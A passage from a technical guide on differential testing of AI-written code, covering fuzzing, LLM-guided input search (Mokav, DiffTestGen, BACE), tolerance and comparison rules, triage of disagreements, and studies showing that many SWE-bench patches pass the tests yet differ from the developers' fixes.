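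However, an input can run a faulty line without exposing the fault. The input *n* = 1 can run every line of Hassnain's two hexagonal-number functions, *n*(2*n* − 1) and the faulty *n*<sup>2</sup>, yet both return 1. They differ for every larger *n*, but a fuzzer guided only by coverage may not try one, because it would add no coverage. Coverage also cannot guide a fuzzer towards missing code. If the candidate has no branch for leap years, a leap year adds no coverage there. The tester should therefore measure coverage in the reference too, since it may have that branch.

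Fuzzers are also poor at producing structured inputs such as custom objects, network connections and database cursors. For these inputs, He et al. suggest property-based testing, in which a generator produces well-formed objects.

### EvalPlus and its successors

In 2023, Liu and colleagues used mutation to add tests to HumanEval, then a popular benchmark of 164 short programming problems with reference solutions. They gave ChatGPT each reference solution and some existing tests, and asked it for difficult inputs. Generating every input this way would have been slow and expensive, so their tool, EvalPlus, mutated ChatGPT's inputs to produce many more. This raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.1. EvalPlus then ran each AI-written program and the reference solution on the same inputs and compared the outputs.

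The usual measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled programs passes every test. The new inputs lowered pass@*k* across 26 models, with the largest drop ranging from 19.3% to 28.9% depending on *k*. They also moved two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT above it. Liu and colleagues also found errors in some of HumanEval's reference solutions.

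Showing ChatGPT the reference solution helped it produce valid inputs, but may also have steered it toward cases that the solution already handled. A model given only the requirement might be more likely to generate inputs for cases that the reference omits.

HumanEval+, the version with the added tests, is now mainly of historical interest. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, says that scores on it are close to the maximum and that models have probably seen its problems in training. Kadam re-tested ten techniques for improving AI-written code. On the two models that were most accurate without them, almost every technique lowered the HumanEval+ score, in one case by 9.94 points. On contests held after the models' training cutoffs, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error.

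Such contests have largely replaced HumanEval+ for measuring whether short programs are correct. Some other benchmarks extend the old problems. HumanEval Pro, which *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists among the successors, asks a model to use its solution to one problem in solving another. Only some successors kept EvalPlus's method. Of the two benchmarks in *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), LiveCodeBench runs programs on its own test cases, while Code2Bench uses property-based testing to run them on varied inputs and compares their behaviour with that of a reference implementation.

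### Asking a model for an input that separates two programs

A language model can read both programs and look for an input on which they differ. *Mokav* (Etemadi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that runs the inputs the model suggests and gives it the results.

1. The tester supplies two programs and one example input on which they agree.
2. Mokav runs the example and looks for a variable, present in both programs, that takes a value in one program that it never takes in the other.
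3. The model receives the programs, its own descriptions of their purpose, the example and any difference in variable values. It then proposes ten inputs.
4. Mokav runs both programs on these inputs and stops if the outputs differ for any of them.
5. If they never differ, Mokav analyses the first proposed input in the same way, passes the result to the model and asks again, for up to ten rounds in total.

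Etemadi and colleagues tested Mokav on 1,535 pairs of Python programs from Codeforces. Each pair consisted of a programmer's last wrong answer to a problem and first accepted one, so some input was certain to make their outputs differ. With GPT-3.5, Mokav found such an input for 58.9% of the pairs in the first round and 81.7% after ten. Of the two baselines, Pynguin, which generates tests by evolutionary search, found one for 4.9% of the pairs, and DPP, which asks a model for 100 inputs at once but shows it only one of the two programs, found one for 37.3%. With GPT-4o, Mokav reached 85.5%.

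Most of Mokav's advantage came from the example input, which showed the model what a valid input looked like. Without the example, and the variable values that depend on it, the success rate fell to 26.3%, which is below DPP's. With only the results of running the programs removed, it was still 79.4%. A mutation tool could have started from the same example, but Etemadi and colleagues did not test one, so their figures do not show that a model is better than ordinary mutation at generating inputs.

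Every version of Mokav failed on the same 178 pairs, usually because the model would have had to do exact arithmetic. The programs in one pair differed only in that one computed int(n / k) and the other computed n // k. The first expression uses a floating-point number with 53 bits of precision. For k = 1, the results first differ at n = 2^53 + 1 (9,007,199,254,740,993), so a tester who knows about the 53-bit limit could find the difference by trying numbers just above 2^53.

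Mokav's success rate also fell from 96% for the shortest tenth of the pairs to 72% for the longest tenth, although even the longest programs were small. In a large project, it can be hard to run the relevant code at all. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) addresses this for changes to Python projects, where the old version serves as the reference. If a change affects a private function, the tool traces calls backwards to public functions that lead to it. It then gives the model up to five of the shortest routes, with instructions for calling each public function.

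After running the model's tests, DiffTestGen measures how much of the changed code they covered in both versions:

union coverage = (changed lines run in old version + changed lines run in new version) / (all changed lines in both versions).

If a test runs three of four changed lines in the old version and all six in the new one, its union coverage is 90%. Because this measure counts both versions, code that exists only in the old one also guides the search. The tool marks the lines that have not yet run, shows them to the model with an existing test that came close to running them, and asks for more tests. It stops when coverage is complete or no longer improves.

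DiffTestGen found a difference in behaviour for 350 of 439 changes to four open-source projects. Testora, the earlier tool on which Hu and colleagues built DiffTestGen, found one for 251. When Testora requested 100 tests per change instead of 20, it found differences for only 26 more changes. Adding only the call routes to Testora raised its total to 330, while adding only coverage feedback raised it to 261. As with Mokav, most of the gain came from telling the model how to run the code. On 34 changes from another dataset, DiffTestGen and a rival called ChaCo each found differences for 21 when both used GPT-4o mini.

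Unlike Mokav's pairs, not all of these changes produced a difference in behaviour. All three versions of the search failed on 69 of the 439 changes, mostly ones such as refactoring that should not affect behaviour. Many of the differences that DiffTestGen found were intended. For 70 changes, only DiffTestGen exposed a difference. A language model classified seven of those changes as regressions, and Hu and colleagues confirmed five of them by hand.

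### Separating many candidates

A tester with many candidates for one requirement can run them all on the same inputs. He et al. fuzz one candidate for a minute and run all 18 candidates on the resulting inputs. If the candidates are functions, a model first writes a small program that turns the fuzzer's bytes into valid arguments, which worked for 94.5% of tasks on average.

The fuzzing method raised GPT-4o mini's score on LiveCodeBench from 40.9% to 54.4%. A majority vote on model-written tests reached 46.6%, and SkyCoder, which also has a model write the inputs, reached 47.7%. SkyCoder took 9.9 hours, compared with 22 minutes for fuzzing. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, however, fuzzing scored 47.9%, below the majority vote's 50.8%. Across all the models and settings, fuzzing's gain over a single program ranged from 0.5 to 13.5 percentage points.

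These scores depend on both the inputs and the rule for choosing a program, and He and colleagues do not report how often the fuzzer separated a correct program from a wrong one. They expect it to matter little which candidate is fuzzed, since all the candidates should do the same thing. But if the chosen candidate lacks a branch for a special case, the fuzzer may never try that case, even if other candidates handle it.

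*BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) adapts Mokav's method but asks the model for a script that generates inputs instead of the inputs themselves. This should help with problems like the 53-bit one, because the script can do the arithmetic. BACE keeps a population of candidate programs and tests, and it uses the script when two candidates have passed and failed exactly the same tests. If the script finds an input on which their outputs differ, BACE saves that input as two tests, one expecting each output. At least one of the tests must be wrong, so BACE adjusts its confidence in both according to which programs pass them.

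GPT-5-Mini solved 45.0% of 80 recent contest problems alone, 64.2% with the best competing system (CodeSIM), and 66.7% with BACE. The figures for GPT-OSS-120b were 57.5%, 67.5% and 72.5%. With GPT-5-Mini, BACE's lead over CodeSIM is only two problems, less than the typical variation between runs. BACE also evolves ordinary tests, and Silva and Perera did not measure its performance without the search for distinguishing inputs, so it is unclear how much that search contributes.

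### How many random inputs to use

A program that fails on a share *p* of random inputs has a (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of passing *n* random tests. The agents' launch programs that failed on 419 inputs in a million therefore each had a (1 − 0.000419)<sup>200</sup>, or about 92%, chance of passing all 200 acceptance tests.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester must choose *n* so that the probability of passing every test is only 5%:

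*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

For the launch program this gives about 7,150 inputs. The same calculation for other failure rates gives:

| Failure rate | Chance of passing 200 random tests | Random tests for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | 2,995 |
| 419 in a million | 92% | about 7,150 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99.98% | about 3 million |

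A fast function can run on 7,150 inputs almost immediately, but a program that takes a minute per input would need nearly five days. For a slow program, it makes sense to try boundary cases first.

The table assumes that the tester notices every failure, which comparison with a reference does not guarantee.

### What the counts allow

If the programs disagree on a fraction *d* of all inputs, the chance that *n* random inputs produce no disagreement is (1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This is below 5% when *d* is greater than about 3/*n*, so a tester who finds no disagreement can say with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is at most about 3/*n*. That limit is 0.03% for 10,000 inputs and 0.0003% for a million.

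A limit on how often two programs disagree does not limit how often the candidate is wrong. Two of the sixteen launch versions that appear to share their 419 failing inputs could agree on a million inputs if their wrong outputs match. The tester would correctly conclude that they disagree on at most about three inputs in a million, even though each was wrong on 419 in a million.

To put an upper limit on the candidate's error rate, the tester needs separate evidence about the reference. The two must disagree whenever the candidate is wrong and the reference is right, so the candidate's error rate is at most the reference's error rate plus *d*, the rate at which they disagree. Suppose other evidence shows that the reference is wrong on at most one input in 100,000. If 300,000 random inputs then produce no disagreement, the candidate is wrong on at most about two in 100,000.

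When there are disagreements, they set a minimum for the two error rates together. If each input has only one right answer, at least one program is wrong on every disagreement, so

candidate's error rate + reference's error rate ≥ *d*.

For example, 50 disagreements in 10,000 inputs mean that the two programs' error rates on those inputs add up to at least 0.5%. At least one program must therefore be wrong on 0.25% or more of them, but the count does not show which. Because the inputs are a random sample, the disagreement rate over the whole distribution could reasonably be anywhere from 0.37% to 0.66%. The error rates can add up to more than *d*, because an input that both programs get wrong counts towards both. In the earlier example with 100,000 inputs, the programs disagreed on 0.5%, but their error rates added up to 1%.

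Any rate estimated from random inputs applies only to the distribution that produced them. The payment function with the February fault is wrong on 0.34% of the century's dates. But if a company charges all its customers on the last day of the month, the function is wrong on 50 of 1,200 payment dates, or 4.2%.

The 3/*n* limit is valid only if each input is an independent draw from the distribution of interest, so it fails for inputs that a fuzzer or model has chosen. If a tester ran the same date 10,000 times, the formula would give a limit of 0.03%, but the tester would have learned about only one date. A fuzzer's inputs are more varied, but each comes from an earlier one, and 10,000 mutations of a date in March may never reach January. A model may keep proposing similar examples, and in a feedback loop its proposals also depend on earlier results.

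For the same reason, the share of such inputs that produce a disagreement is a poor guide to how often disagreements occur in ordinary use. In Hu and colleagues' evaluation, 27.8% of DiffTestGen's tests exposed a difference, but the tool generates tests for that purpose. The minimum for the sum of the error rates still holds on the tested inputs, however the tester chose them.

A better way to judge a directed search is to run it on pairs of programs known to differ, as Etemadi and colleagues did. Suppose that 50 of 100 pairs differ and that the search finds the difference in 82% of those, close to Mokav's rate. It will find 41 differences and miss 9. A pair for which it finds nothing then has a 9 in 59 chance of differing, or about 15%, down from 50% before the search. This estimate is useful only if the test pairs resemble the programs the tester wants to compare.

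The tester should also draw new random inputs after the last repair. If a coding agent has corrected the candidate until it matches the reference on 10,000 inputs, agreement on those inputs no longer supports the 3/*n* limit, because the agent has fitted the code to them. The old inputs are still useful for checking that a later change has not reintroduced a fault.

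## Comparing outputs and deciding which side is wrong

New inputs help only if the tester notices when a program handles one incorrectly. The tester therefore needs a rule for which differences in output count as disagreements, and a way to decide which program is wrong in each case.

### What to compare

Programs often do more than return a value. A billing program may return the right payment date but save the wrong one in the customer's file. To catch this, the tester can give each program its own copy of the same starting files and database, then compare the copies as well as the returned values. Each program also needs its own copy of the input. If a harness passes one list to both programs and the first sorts it in place, the second receives the sorted list.

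Errors are harder to compare because two programs rarely report them in the same words. *DIFFSPEC* (Rao, Ramananandro and colleagues, 2024) compared four validators for WebAssembly, a bytecode format that web browsers run. The validators described errors in varying detail, so the study recorded only whether each one accepted or rejected a program. This avoids false alarms over differences in wording, but a validator that rejects a program for the wrong reason counts as right. The harness should also report every timeout, even if both programs time out.

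Much depends on the rule for comparing outputs. *CornerCase* (Singha, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates tests from the standards for five internet protocols and runs them on 38 existing implementations. One test asks web servers for a path containing an encoded null byte, a character with the value zero. Most servers refused with status code 400 ("bad request") or 404 ("not found"), and either is reasonable. But H2O redirected the client to an equivalent path, which can start an endless loop, and Caddy returned 500, an internal error.

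Requiring identical status codes would flag the difference between 400 and 404, which is a false alarm. Checking only whether the server delivered a file would treat all four responses as the same and miss both bugs. Comparing only the first digit of the status code works well here because it groups 400 with 404 and separates them from 301 (H2O's redirect) and 500.

The comparison rule also affects how many disagreements the tester has to examine. For QUIC, a protocol for encrypted connections, CornerCase recorded only whether the opening handshake succeeded, and 16 of 328 tests (5%) produced a disagreement. For the mail protocol SMTP, it compared three-digit reply codes, and 526 of 630 tests (83%) produced a disagreement. The protocols and programs also differ, so the rule is unlikely to be the only reason for the gap.

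### Differences that do not matter

Most harmless differences have a known cause, and the tester can write a narrow rule for each.

| Cause | Rule that removes the difference | Error that the rule can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Order of items | Sort both lists before comparing them | Wrong order, if the requirement specifies one |
| Layout | Read both outputs into the same data structure and compare the data | A layout that the next program cannot read |
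| Current time | Give both programs the same simulated clock | A mistake in reading the real clock |
| Random numbers | Give both programs the same seed or the same recorded numbers | A fault in generating the numbers |
| Rounding | Accept numbers that are close enough | A small but real error |
| Several valid answers | Check each answer against the requirement | Anything that the check leaves out |

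ChatGPT's function for finding the common elements of two lists illustrates the first row. Its only fault was that it could return the elements in the wrong order, so sorting both outputs before comparing them would have hidden the fault. Comparing the outputs as sets would be even less strict, because it would also ignore repeated elements.

Simulating the clock is better than deleting timestamps from the output, because deleting them would hide a wrong date. Giving both programs the same seed makes their random numbers match only if they use the same generator and draw from it in the same order. Otherwise the harness has to supply the numbers.

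If a requirement allows several answers, the harness should not require the two outputs to be identical. For example, two delivery planners may return different routes of the same length. The harness can check that each route visits every stop and then compare the lengths. If one route is longer, the planner that returned it has not found the shortest route, so nobody has to decide by hand which planner is wrong.

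It is safest to begin with exact equality and relax it for one cause of mismatch at a time. Although this can produce false alarms, they are easy to notice and take only some time to investigate, and a strict rule is less likely to let a real error pass unnoticed.

### How close is close enough?

Computers store most fractions only approximately, so the result of a calculation can depend on how the program performs it. *Comparing floating point numbers 2012 edition* (2012) calculates 1 from a stored 0.1 in three ways. Adding it repeatedly gives 1.000000119209290, while two forms of multiplication give 1.000000000000000 and 1.000000014901161. (Other compilers and processors may give different results.) A test for exact equality would report a disagreement between every pair.

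A common rule accepts *a* and *b* if

|*a* − *b*| ≤ max(*A*, *R* × max(|*a*|, |*b*|)),

where *A* is an absolute tolerance and *R* a relative one. The absolute part is needed near zero, where even a tiny difference can be large in proportion. The relative part is needed for very large numbers, where neighbouring stored values may be more than 1 apart. But a relative tolerance of one part in a million would also accept an error of €5 in a balance of €5 million. One way to choose the tolerance is to run the reference at its normal precision and at a higher one, and allow slightly more than the largest difference between the two.

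Closeness also differs from equality in that two results can both be close to a third but not to each other. With a tolerance of 0.00000011, for example, the other two results above are both close to 1.000000014901161 but not to each other. A tester who groups three or more programs by their outputs can therefore get different groups depending on which program comes first.

Values can fall on the boundary of even a very small tolerance. Dyalog, which makes a version of the programming language APL, calculates that at a relative tolerance of 10<sup>−14</sup>, up to about 180 floating-point numbers count as equal to a typical value. It warns that a program handling many similar values will probably encounter one on the boundary eventually, and that the slightest change in the values makes the problem disappear. The harness should therefore save inputs and outputs at full precision, because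 a rounded copy may not reproduce the disagreement.

### The consistent comparison problem

Two correct programs can give completely different outputs when they compare a calculated number with a threshold and act on the result (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989, *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*). Their numbers can differ slightly even if both calculations are correct, and if the threshold lies between them, the programs take different paths.

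Suppose a controller must open a valve when the total flow through three pipes exceeds 0.6, and the readings are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In double-precision arithmetic, a program that adds them in that order gets 0.6000000000000001 and opens the valve, while one that adds them in reverse gets 0.6 and leaves it shut. No flow meter is accurate to sixteen digits, so neither program is wrong in any practical sense. Allowing a tolerance when comparing the outputs would not help, because it would have to count an open valve and a shut one as the same.

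Rounding the total before comparing it doesn't solve the problem. If both programs round to one decimal place, totals of 0.6499999 and 0.6500001 become 0.6 and 0.7, and the valves differ again. Any rule that turns a number into a yes or no has a threshold, and two nearly equal numbers can fall on opposite sides of it. Brilliant and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee consistent results when versions make such comparisons, and that an N-version system may fail to reach a consensus even though none of its versions has failed. *Software Fault Tolerance Techniques and Implementation* lists the problem among the limits of voting as a way to detect errors.

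Random readings with many digits will almost never hit the threshold precisely, but real data often consist of round numbers, and boundary tests are designed to include threshold values.

A tester can have both programs report the total and the valve's position. If the totals agree within the tolerance and both are close to 0.6, the harness can log a difference in valve position separately instead of treating it as an error. This exception would also hide a bug that opens the valve at 0.6 instead of only above it. To catch that bug, the tester can set the threshold to 0.75 and use readings of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375. A computer stores all four numbers exactly, so adding the readings in any order gives 0.75, and a correct program must leave the valve shut.

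Whether a case like this is harmless depends on the requirement. If the three numbers were amounts of money, the exact total would be €0.60, and a program that treated it as more would be wrong. Programs that count in whole cents avoid the problem.

### The angle in the launch program

A tolerance can make equivalent programs disagree, as it did in the 2026 repetition of Knight and Leveson's experiment. Two of the fifteen launch conditions test whether the angle formed by three radar points differs enough from π radians, a straight line. The reference checked whether the interior angle θ was less than π − ε, where ε is an input. Versions written with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview checked whether the angle on the other side, 2π − θ, was greater than π + ε.

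In exact arithmetic the two checks are equivalent, because θ is below its threshold by the same amount that 2π − θ is above its own. But the programs had to use the specification's comparison function, which treats two numbers as equal if they differ by less than a relative tolerance. Since π + ε is larger than π − ε, the second check allows a larger difference.

Ron and colleagues do not give the size of the tolerance, so suppose that it is one millionth of the threshold, that ε is 1, and that θ is 0.000003 below its threshold:

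| | Reference | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Angle | 2.1415897 | 4.1415957 |
| Threshold | 2.1415927 | 4.1415927 |
| Difference | 0.0000030 | 0.0000030 |
| Largest difference treated as equal | 0.0000021 | 0.0000041 |
| Result | Less than the threshold, so the condition holds | Equal to the threshold, so it does not hold |

In general, if the tolerance is a fraction *R* of the threshold, the programs disagree when the difference lies between *R*(π − ε) and *R*(π + ε). An absolute tolerance would have been the same for both checks, so they would have agreed apart from rounding.

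The experiment counted these disagreements as failures of the Gemini versions because their output differed from the reference's. But Ron and colleagues trace the difference to the specification, which does not make clear which angle to use, so it is fairer to say that the requirement was ambiguous. This hardly affects the main result, since most of the shared failures came from the mistaken shortcut about circles.

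### From a disagreement to a verdict

A tester can take each disagreement through the same five steps.

1. *Rerun it.* Run each program twice from a clean state to see whether it agrees with itself. If it doesn't, look for a clock, a random number or a file left over from an earlier test. An output that changes from run to run can still be a real bug, for example if the program is reading memory that it should not.
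2. *Shrink the input.* Remove parts of it for as long as the programs still disagree. For the angle conditions, an input with 100 radar points might shrink to three. Keep the original too, because shrinking sometimes ends at a different bug.
3. *Check that the input is valid* according to the requirement.
4. *Return to the requirement.* Work out the correct output from the text, preferably before finding out which program gave which answer.
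5. *Assign a verdict.* There are five possibilities.

| Verdict | Example from the payment function | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate wrong | The candidate ignores leap years | Correct the candidate and keep the input as a test |
| Reference wrong | The reference goes from 31 January to 3 March | Leave the candidate alone, correct the reference and rerun the earlier inputs |
| Both wrong | The programs return 28 February and 2 March 2028, but the correct date is 29 February | Correct each program from the requirement |
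| Requirement silent | The text does not say whether a payment due on a Sunday moves to Monday | Get a decision, add it to the requirement and judge again |
| Invalid input | The payment date is 31 February, which the requirement excludes | Stop generating such inputs |

Rerunning the earlier inputs after correcting the reference can reveal cases where the candidate made the same mistake. The two outputs matched on those inputs while both were wrong, but they differ once the reference is right.

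All the implementations being compared can be wrong at once. Rao and colleagues tested versions of eBPF, a technology for running small programs safely inside an operating system's kernel. In one test, a jump instruction should have led the program to return 1. The Windows version returned 0, a version called uBPF returned 7ffff338a820, which looks like a memory address, and Linux reported an error.

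When the programmers are careful, unclear requirements may be the most common cause of disagreement. Bishop reports that in the PODS reactor project, every fault found by testing the finished programs against each other came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements, and none was a design fault. The teams often interpreted these gaps differently, so five of the faults each appeared in only one program, and comparison could expose them.

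Whoever settles an unclear point should send the answer to both programs' authors. In a UCLA experiment with six versions, Bishop traces two shared faults to illegible text and to a failure to act on a change in the specification.

### Why the reference should not win by default

Changing the candidate whenever it differs from the reference, without checking the requirement, works tolerably well at first, when the candidate has many more errors, but becomes less reliable as the candidate improves. Suppose the candidate is wrong on one input in 1,000, the reference is wrong on one in 100,000, and they are never wrong on the same input. The reference is at fault in about 1% of disagreements. If repairs bring the candidate down to one error in 100,000, the reference is at fault in half of them.

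The default therefore becomes less reliable as the candidate improves. By that stage, a coding agent told to make the outputs match would copy the reference's bugs in half of its repairs.

Popular programs can be wrong too. CornerCase found that nginx, one of the most widely used web servers, serves files in response to some requests with an invalid internet address in the Host header, where it should refuse them. Its developers have acknowledged the bug. Anyone who tested a new AI-written server against nginx and always sided with nginx would teach the new server to accept these requests as well. Singha and colleagues also reported a fault in BIND, which they describe as the de facto standard for domain-name servers. It sometimes returns only part of a set of text records without marking the reply as incomplete. They reported the same fault in two other servers, so a vote that happened to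 include these three would have upheld it. (The developers had not yet confirmed these reports.)

### Sorting thousands of disagreements

Checking each disagreement against the requirement is practical for twenty disagreements but not for thousands. Rao and colleagues' system, DiffSpec, prompts GPT-4 to write tests from the eBPF specification, the source code of two implementations and descriptions of old bugs. It produced 1,901 tests on which at least two of three eBPF versions behaved differently. In the same amount of time, a conventional fuzzer made 200,000 attempts and produced four such tests.

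Rao and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 of the 1,901 tests by hand and found four bugs, all of which the maintainers confirmed. One bug made Linux leak kernel data. A test read four zero bytes of memory and should have returned 0, but Linux returned ffff8b09dc604100. They do not report how many of the 200 tests pointed to each bug or how many were false alarms. They list some harmless, expected causes of differences between the versions, such as calls to helper functions.

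Several tests can expose the same bug, so a sample of tests may find most of the common bugs but miss the rare ones. A bug exposed by 27 of the 1,901 tests had about a 95% chance of appearing in the sample, while a bug exposed by only one test had about a 10% chance.

Majority voting would have settled all 1,901 tests at once, but not reliably. The Windows version and uBPF differed on only 226 tests. On the other 1,675, they agreed with each other and disagreed with Linux, so voting would have marked Linux as wrong every time. But some of the tests in the collection read registers that they had never set, and such tests may have no correct result.

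The number of disagreements is also a poor guide to the number of bugs. Rao and colleagues compared three WebAssembly validators with the official reference implementation and found 299 disagreements. Wasmtime accounted for 256, the V8 engine in Google Chrome for 37, and a research engine called Wizard for six. They found two bugs, both in Wizard. Fuzzing also produced 74 disagreements between Wizard and the reference implementation, all caused by a deliberate size limit in Wizard. Once a tester understands such a cause, one narrow rule can remove all the disagreements it produces.

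CornerCase uses a language model, GPT-5, for the initial sorting.

1. The model reads a batch of disagreements, typically five, with the outputs of all the implementations and a description of how the tester set them up.
2. For each disagreement it considers whether a program has broken the standard or whether a configuration setting or a permitted choice could explain the difference. It writes a short comment and gives a score from 0 to 10 for its confidence that there is a real bug.
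3. CornerCase keeps the disagreements above a threshold, usually 8.
4. It groups them by the sentence of the standard that the test was about and by whether the input was just valid or just invalid. It then picks the highest-scoring case from each group.
5. A person examines these cases and reports the real bugs to the developers.

For SMTP, this reduced 526 disagreements to 84 and then to 54, which led to eight bug reports. Across all five protocols, it reduced 1,059 disagreements to 218 and then to 144, which led to 42 reports. The developers have acknowledged 26 of these as bugs and fixed 18 of those 26.

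Singha and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the scores, and one cannot be calculated from these counts. They made 42 reports from 144 cases but often combined several related cases in one report, so the other 102 cases were not necessarily false alarms. The model that scored the results also extracted the rules from the standards and wrote the tests, so if it misread a rule at the start, it might well misread it again when scoring.

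The groups are also imperfect. The model generated the null-byte test twice, once from a sentence about null bytes and once from the general rules for encoding characters, so a single bug could appear in two groups. More seriously, two different bugs may break the same rule and fall into one group, and a person who looks at only the highest-scoring case in that group may miss one of them.

Nobody checked the 841 disagreements that scored below the threshold, so the number of real bugs among them is unknown. A tester can estimate it by examining a random sample of them. If a sample of 100 contained no real bugs, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of about 3%, or about 25 of the 841, with 95% confidence.

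## Accepted SWE-bench patches compared with the developers' fixes

Nobody checked the disagreements that CornerCase discarded, but researchers have checked similar samples for SWE-bench. Each SWE-bench task comes with a *reference patch*, the developers' fix for the issue, and the benchmark's leaderboards hold thousands of AI-written patches for the same tasks. A *plausible patch* is one that passes the benchmark's tests, whether or not it is correct. Comparing plausible patches with reference patches gives an idea of how many errors the tests miss, as long as someone works out which differences are errors.

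### How SWE-bench accepts a patch

SWE-bench contains 2,294 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. Most of the research concerns SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks. OpenAI hired 93 developers to choose them, partly by removing tasks whose tests were too specific or unrelated to the issue. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) counted 133 entries on the Verified leaderboard by September 2025, the best of which resolved 76.8% of the tasks.

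Each task comes from a pull request, a set of changes that resolved an issue and added or changed tests. The solver receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, but no test that exposes the bug. The benchmark then evaluates the solver's patch in three steps.

1. Apply the patch to the old code.
2. Apply the developers' changes to the test files.
3. Run the test files that the pull request changed. They include at least one test that fails on the old code and, usually, others that already passed and must still pass.

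SWE-bench counts an issue as resolved if every test it runs passes. It runs only the test files that the pull request added or changed, and nobody reads the patch.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, measured what this procedure misses. They took 877 plausible patches that three tools (CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands) had written for Verified tasks and ran all the developers' tests in each project, ignoring failures that concerned only coding style. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passed, so the benchmark could have caught them by running tests that already existed. One of the 68 changed how Django encodes session data in an older format and failed a test of the existing function for decoding that format.

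### How PatchDiff finds a difference

The developers' tests cannot reveal a fault that no developer thought to test for. Wang and colleagues therefore built PatchDiff, which searches for *differentiating tests*, which pass under one of two patches and fail under the other. It works in six steps.

1. *Skip identical patches.* PatchDiff drops any patch that matches the reference patch apart from comments.
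2. *Find target functions.* It runs the developers' tests and records each chain of calls that ends at a function changed by either patch. The first function in the chain that is not part of a test becomes a target. If a test calls *f*, which calls *g*, which calls the changed function *h*, the target is *f*. Developers already test *f* directly, so they probably have definite expectations of it.
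3. *Choose up to ten targets*, preferring those with the shortest chains.
4. *Prompt a model.* GPT-4o mini receives both patches, the target function, the relevant surrounding code and a short call chain for each version. It first compares the patches and works out how they affect the target, then writes tests that should pass under one patch and fail under the other. PatchDiff asks for ten attempts per target.
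5. *Repair the tests.* If the tests don't separate the patches and some fail under both, the model sees the results and rewrites them to pass under the reference patch. It gets two rounds of repair.
6. *Remove unsuitable tests.* PatchDiff discards tests that reach the changed code without going through a target. It then runs each remaining test 20 times under each patch, and keeps it if it passes every time under one patch and fails at least once under the other.

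The rule in step 6 is rather lenient. A test that fails at random 3% of the time under either patch has about a 54% chance of passing 20 times in a row and so surviving step 6. Requiring 20 failures under the other patch would remove practically all such tests. But none of the differences that Wang and colleagues later examined by hand appears to have come from an unstable test.

When the model's expected value differs from what the reference patch produces, the repair in step 5 changes the expected value to match. A differentiating test therefore records what the reference patch does, which may not be what the issue requires.

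### The Point2D example

SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, has a Point2D class for points in the plane. Coordinates must be real numbers, so the code checks the imaginary part of each one and raises an error if it is not zero. SymPy also lets users switch off automatic evaluation. A user reported that creating the point (1, 2) with evaluation off produced the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted".

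The cause was the function that extracts the imaginary part. With evaluation off, it returns an object that Python treats as true for any number, so the check fails even for real coordinates. The reference patch tests explicitly whether the imaginary part is known to be non-zero, while CodeStory's patch performs the check only when evaluation is on.

| Point created with evaluation off | Original code | CodeStory's patch | Reference patch |
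|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | Error | Point created | Point created |
| (*i*, 1) | Error | Error missing, point created | Error |

Both patches solve the user's problem and pass the benchmark's tests, but PatchDiff produced a test that distinguishes them by creating the point (*i*, 1) with evaluation off. On this test, the reference patch raises the error and CodeStory's patch does not.

This difference is a real fault, because the user had complained about an error for real coordinates and nothing in the issue suggests that SymPy should start accepting imaginary ones. Wang and colleagues had also compared the two patches by reading them, but they had to look up two other SymPy functions to understand the difference. The test exposes the difference directly, and the benchmark can reuse the test on other patches.

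### What the differences turned out to be

PatchDiff found differentiating tests for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. Of those 260, 215 had passed all the developers' tests. In a subset of 133 patches, PatchDiff found differences for 56. Two general-purpose test generators found none in the same subset, largely because one produced tests for only 3 of the patches and the other for only 40.

PatchDiff missed some behavioral differences. All 68 patches that failed the developers' tests behave differently from the reference patches, but PatchDiff exposed a difference in only 45 of them. At least 283 of the 877 patches (32%) therefore behave differently from the reference patch, and the real number is probably higher.

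Wang and colleagues then examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand, using the issue, the project, both patches and all the test results.

| Verdict | Patches | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 (28.6%) | 11 broke something that had worked before, 6 fixed only part of the problem, 3 made harmful changes unrelated to the issue, and 2 contained plain coding errors |
| Correct | 4 (5.2%) | In 2 cases the reference patch had made an unrelated change, and in 2 the test used an invalid input |
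| Undecided | 51 (66.2%) | The issue does not say which behaviour is right |

Half of the 22 wrong patches had already failed the developers' full test suite. The other half were new discoveries.

The undecided patches mostly correspond to the verdict "requirement silent" in the procedure for settling disagreements. In one of them, users of the plotting library Matplotlib could not save a figure in Python's own file format because the figure contained a *canvas*, an object that Python cannot save. CodeStory's patch removes the canvas before saving, so it is missing when the user reloads the figure. The reference patch doesn't save the canvas either, but keeps it accessible after loading. The issue requires only that saving work, so neither behaviour is clearly wrong. A maintainer could settle the question quickly, but the solver cannot ask one during the benchmark.

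The reference patch can even be the worse of the two. Another pair of patches changed how SymPy writes commas when it converts a tuple, a fixed list of values, into Python code. A tuple with one item needs a comma after the item, and both patches write (1,). The reference patch adds this comma to every tuple, while Learn-by-interact's patch adds it only when there is one item. For two items they write (1, 2,) and (1, 2), which mean the same thing to Python. For an empty tuple, going by the code that Wang and colleagues print, the reference patch writes (,), which is not valid Python, and Learn-by-interact's patch writes (), which is valid. A test that took the reference patch as correct would reject the valid output.

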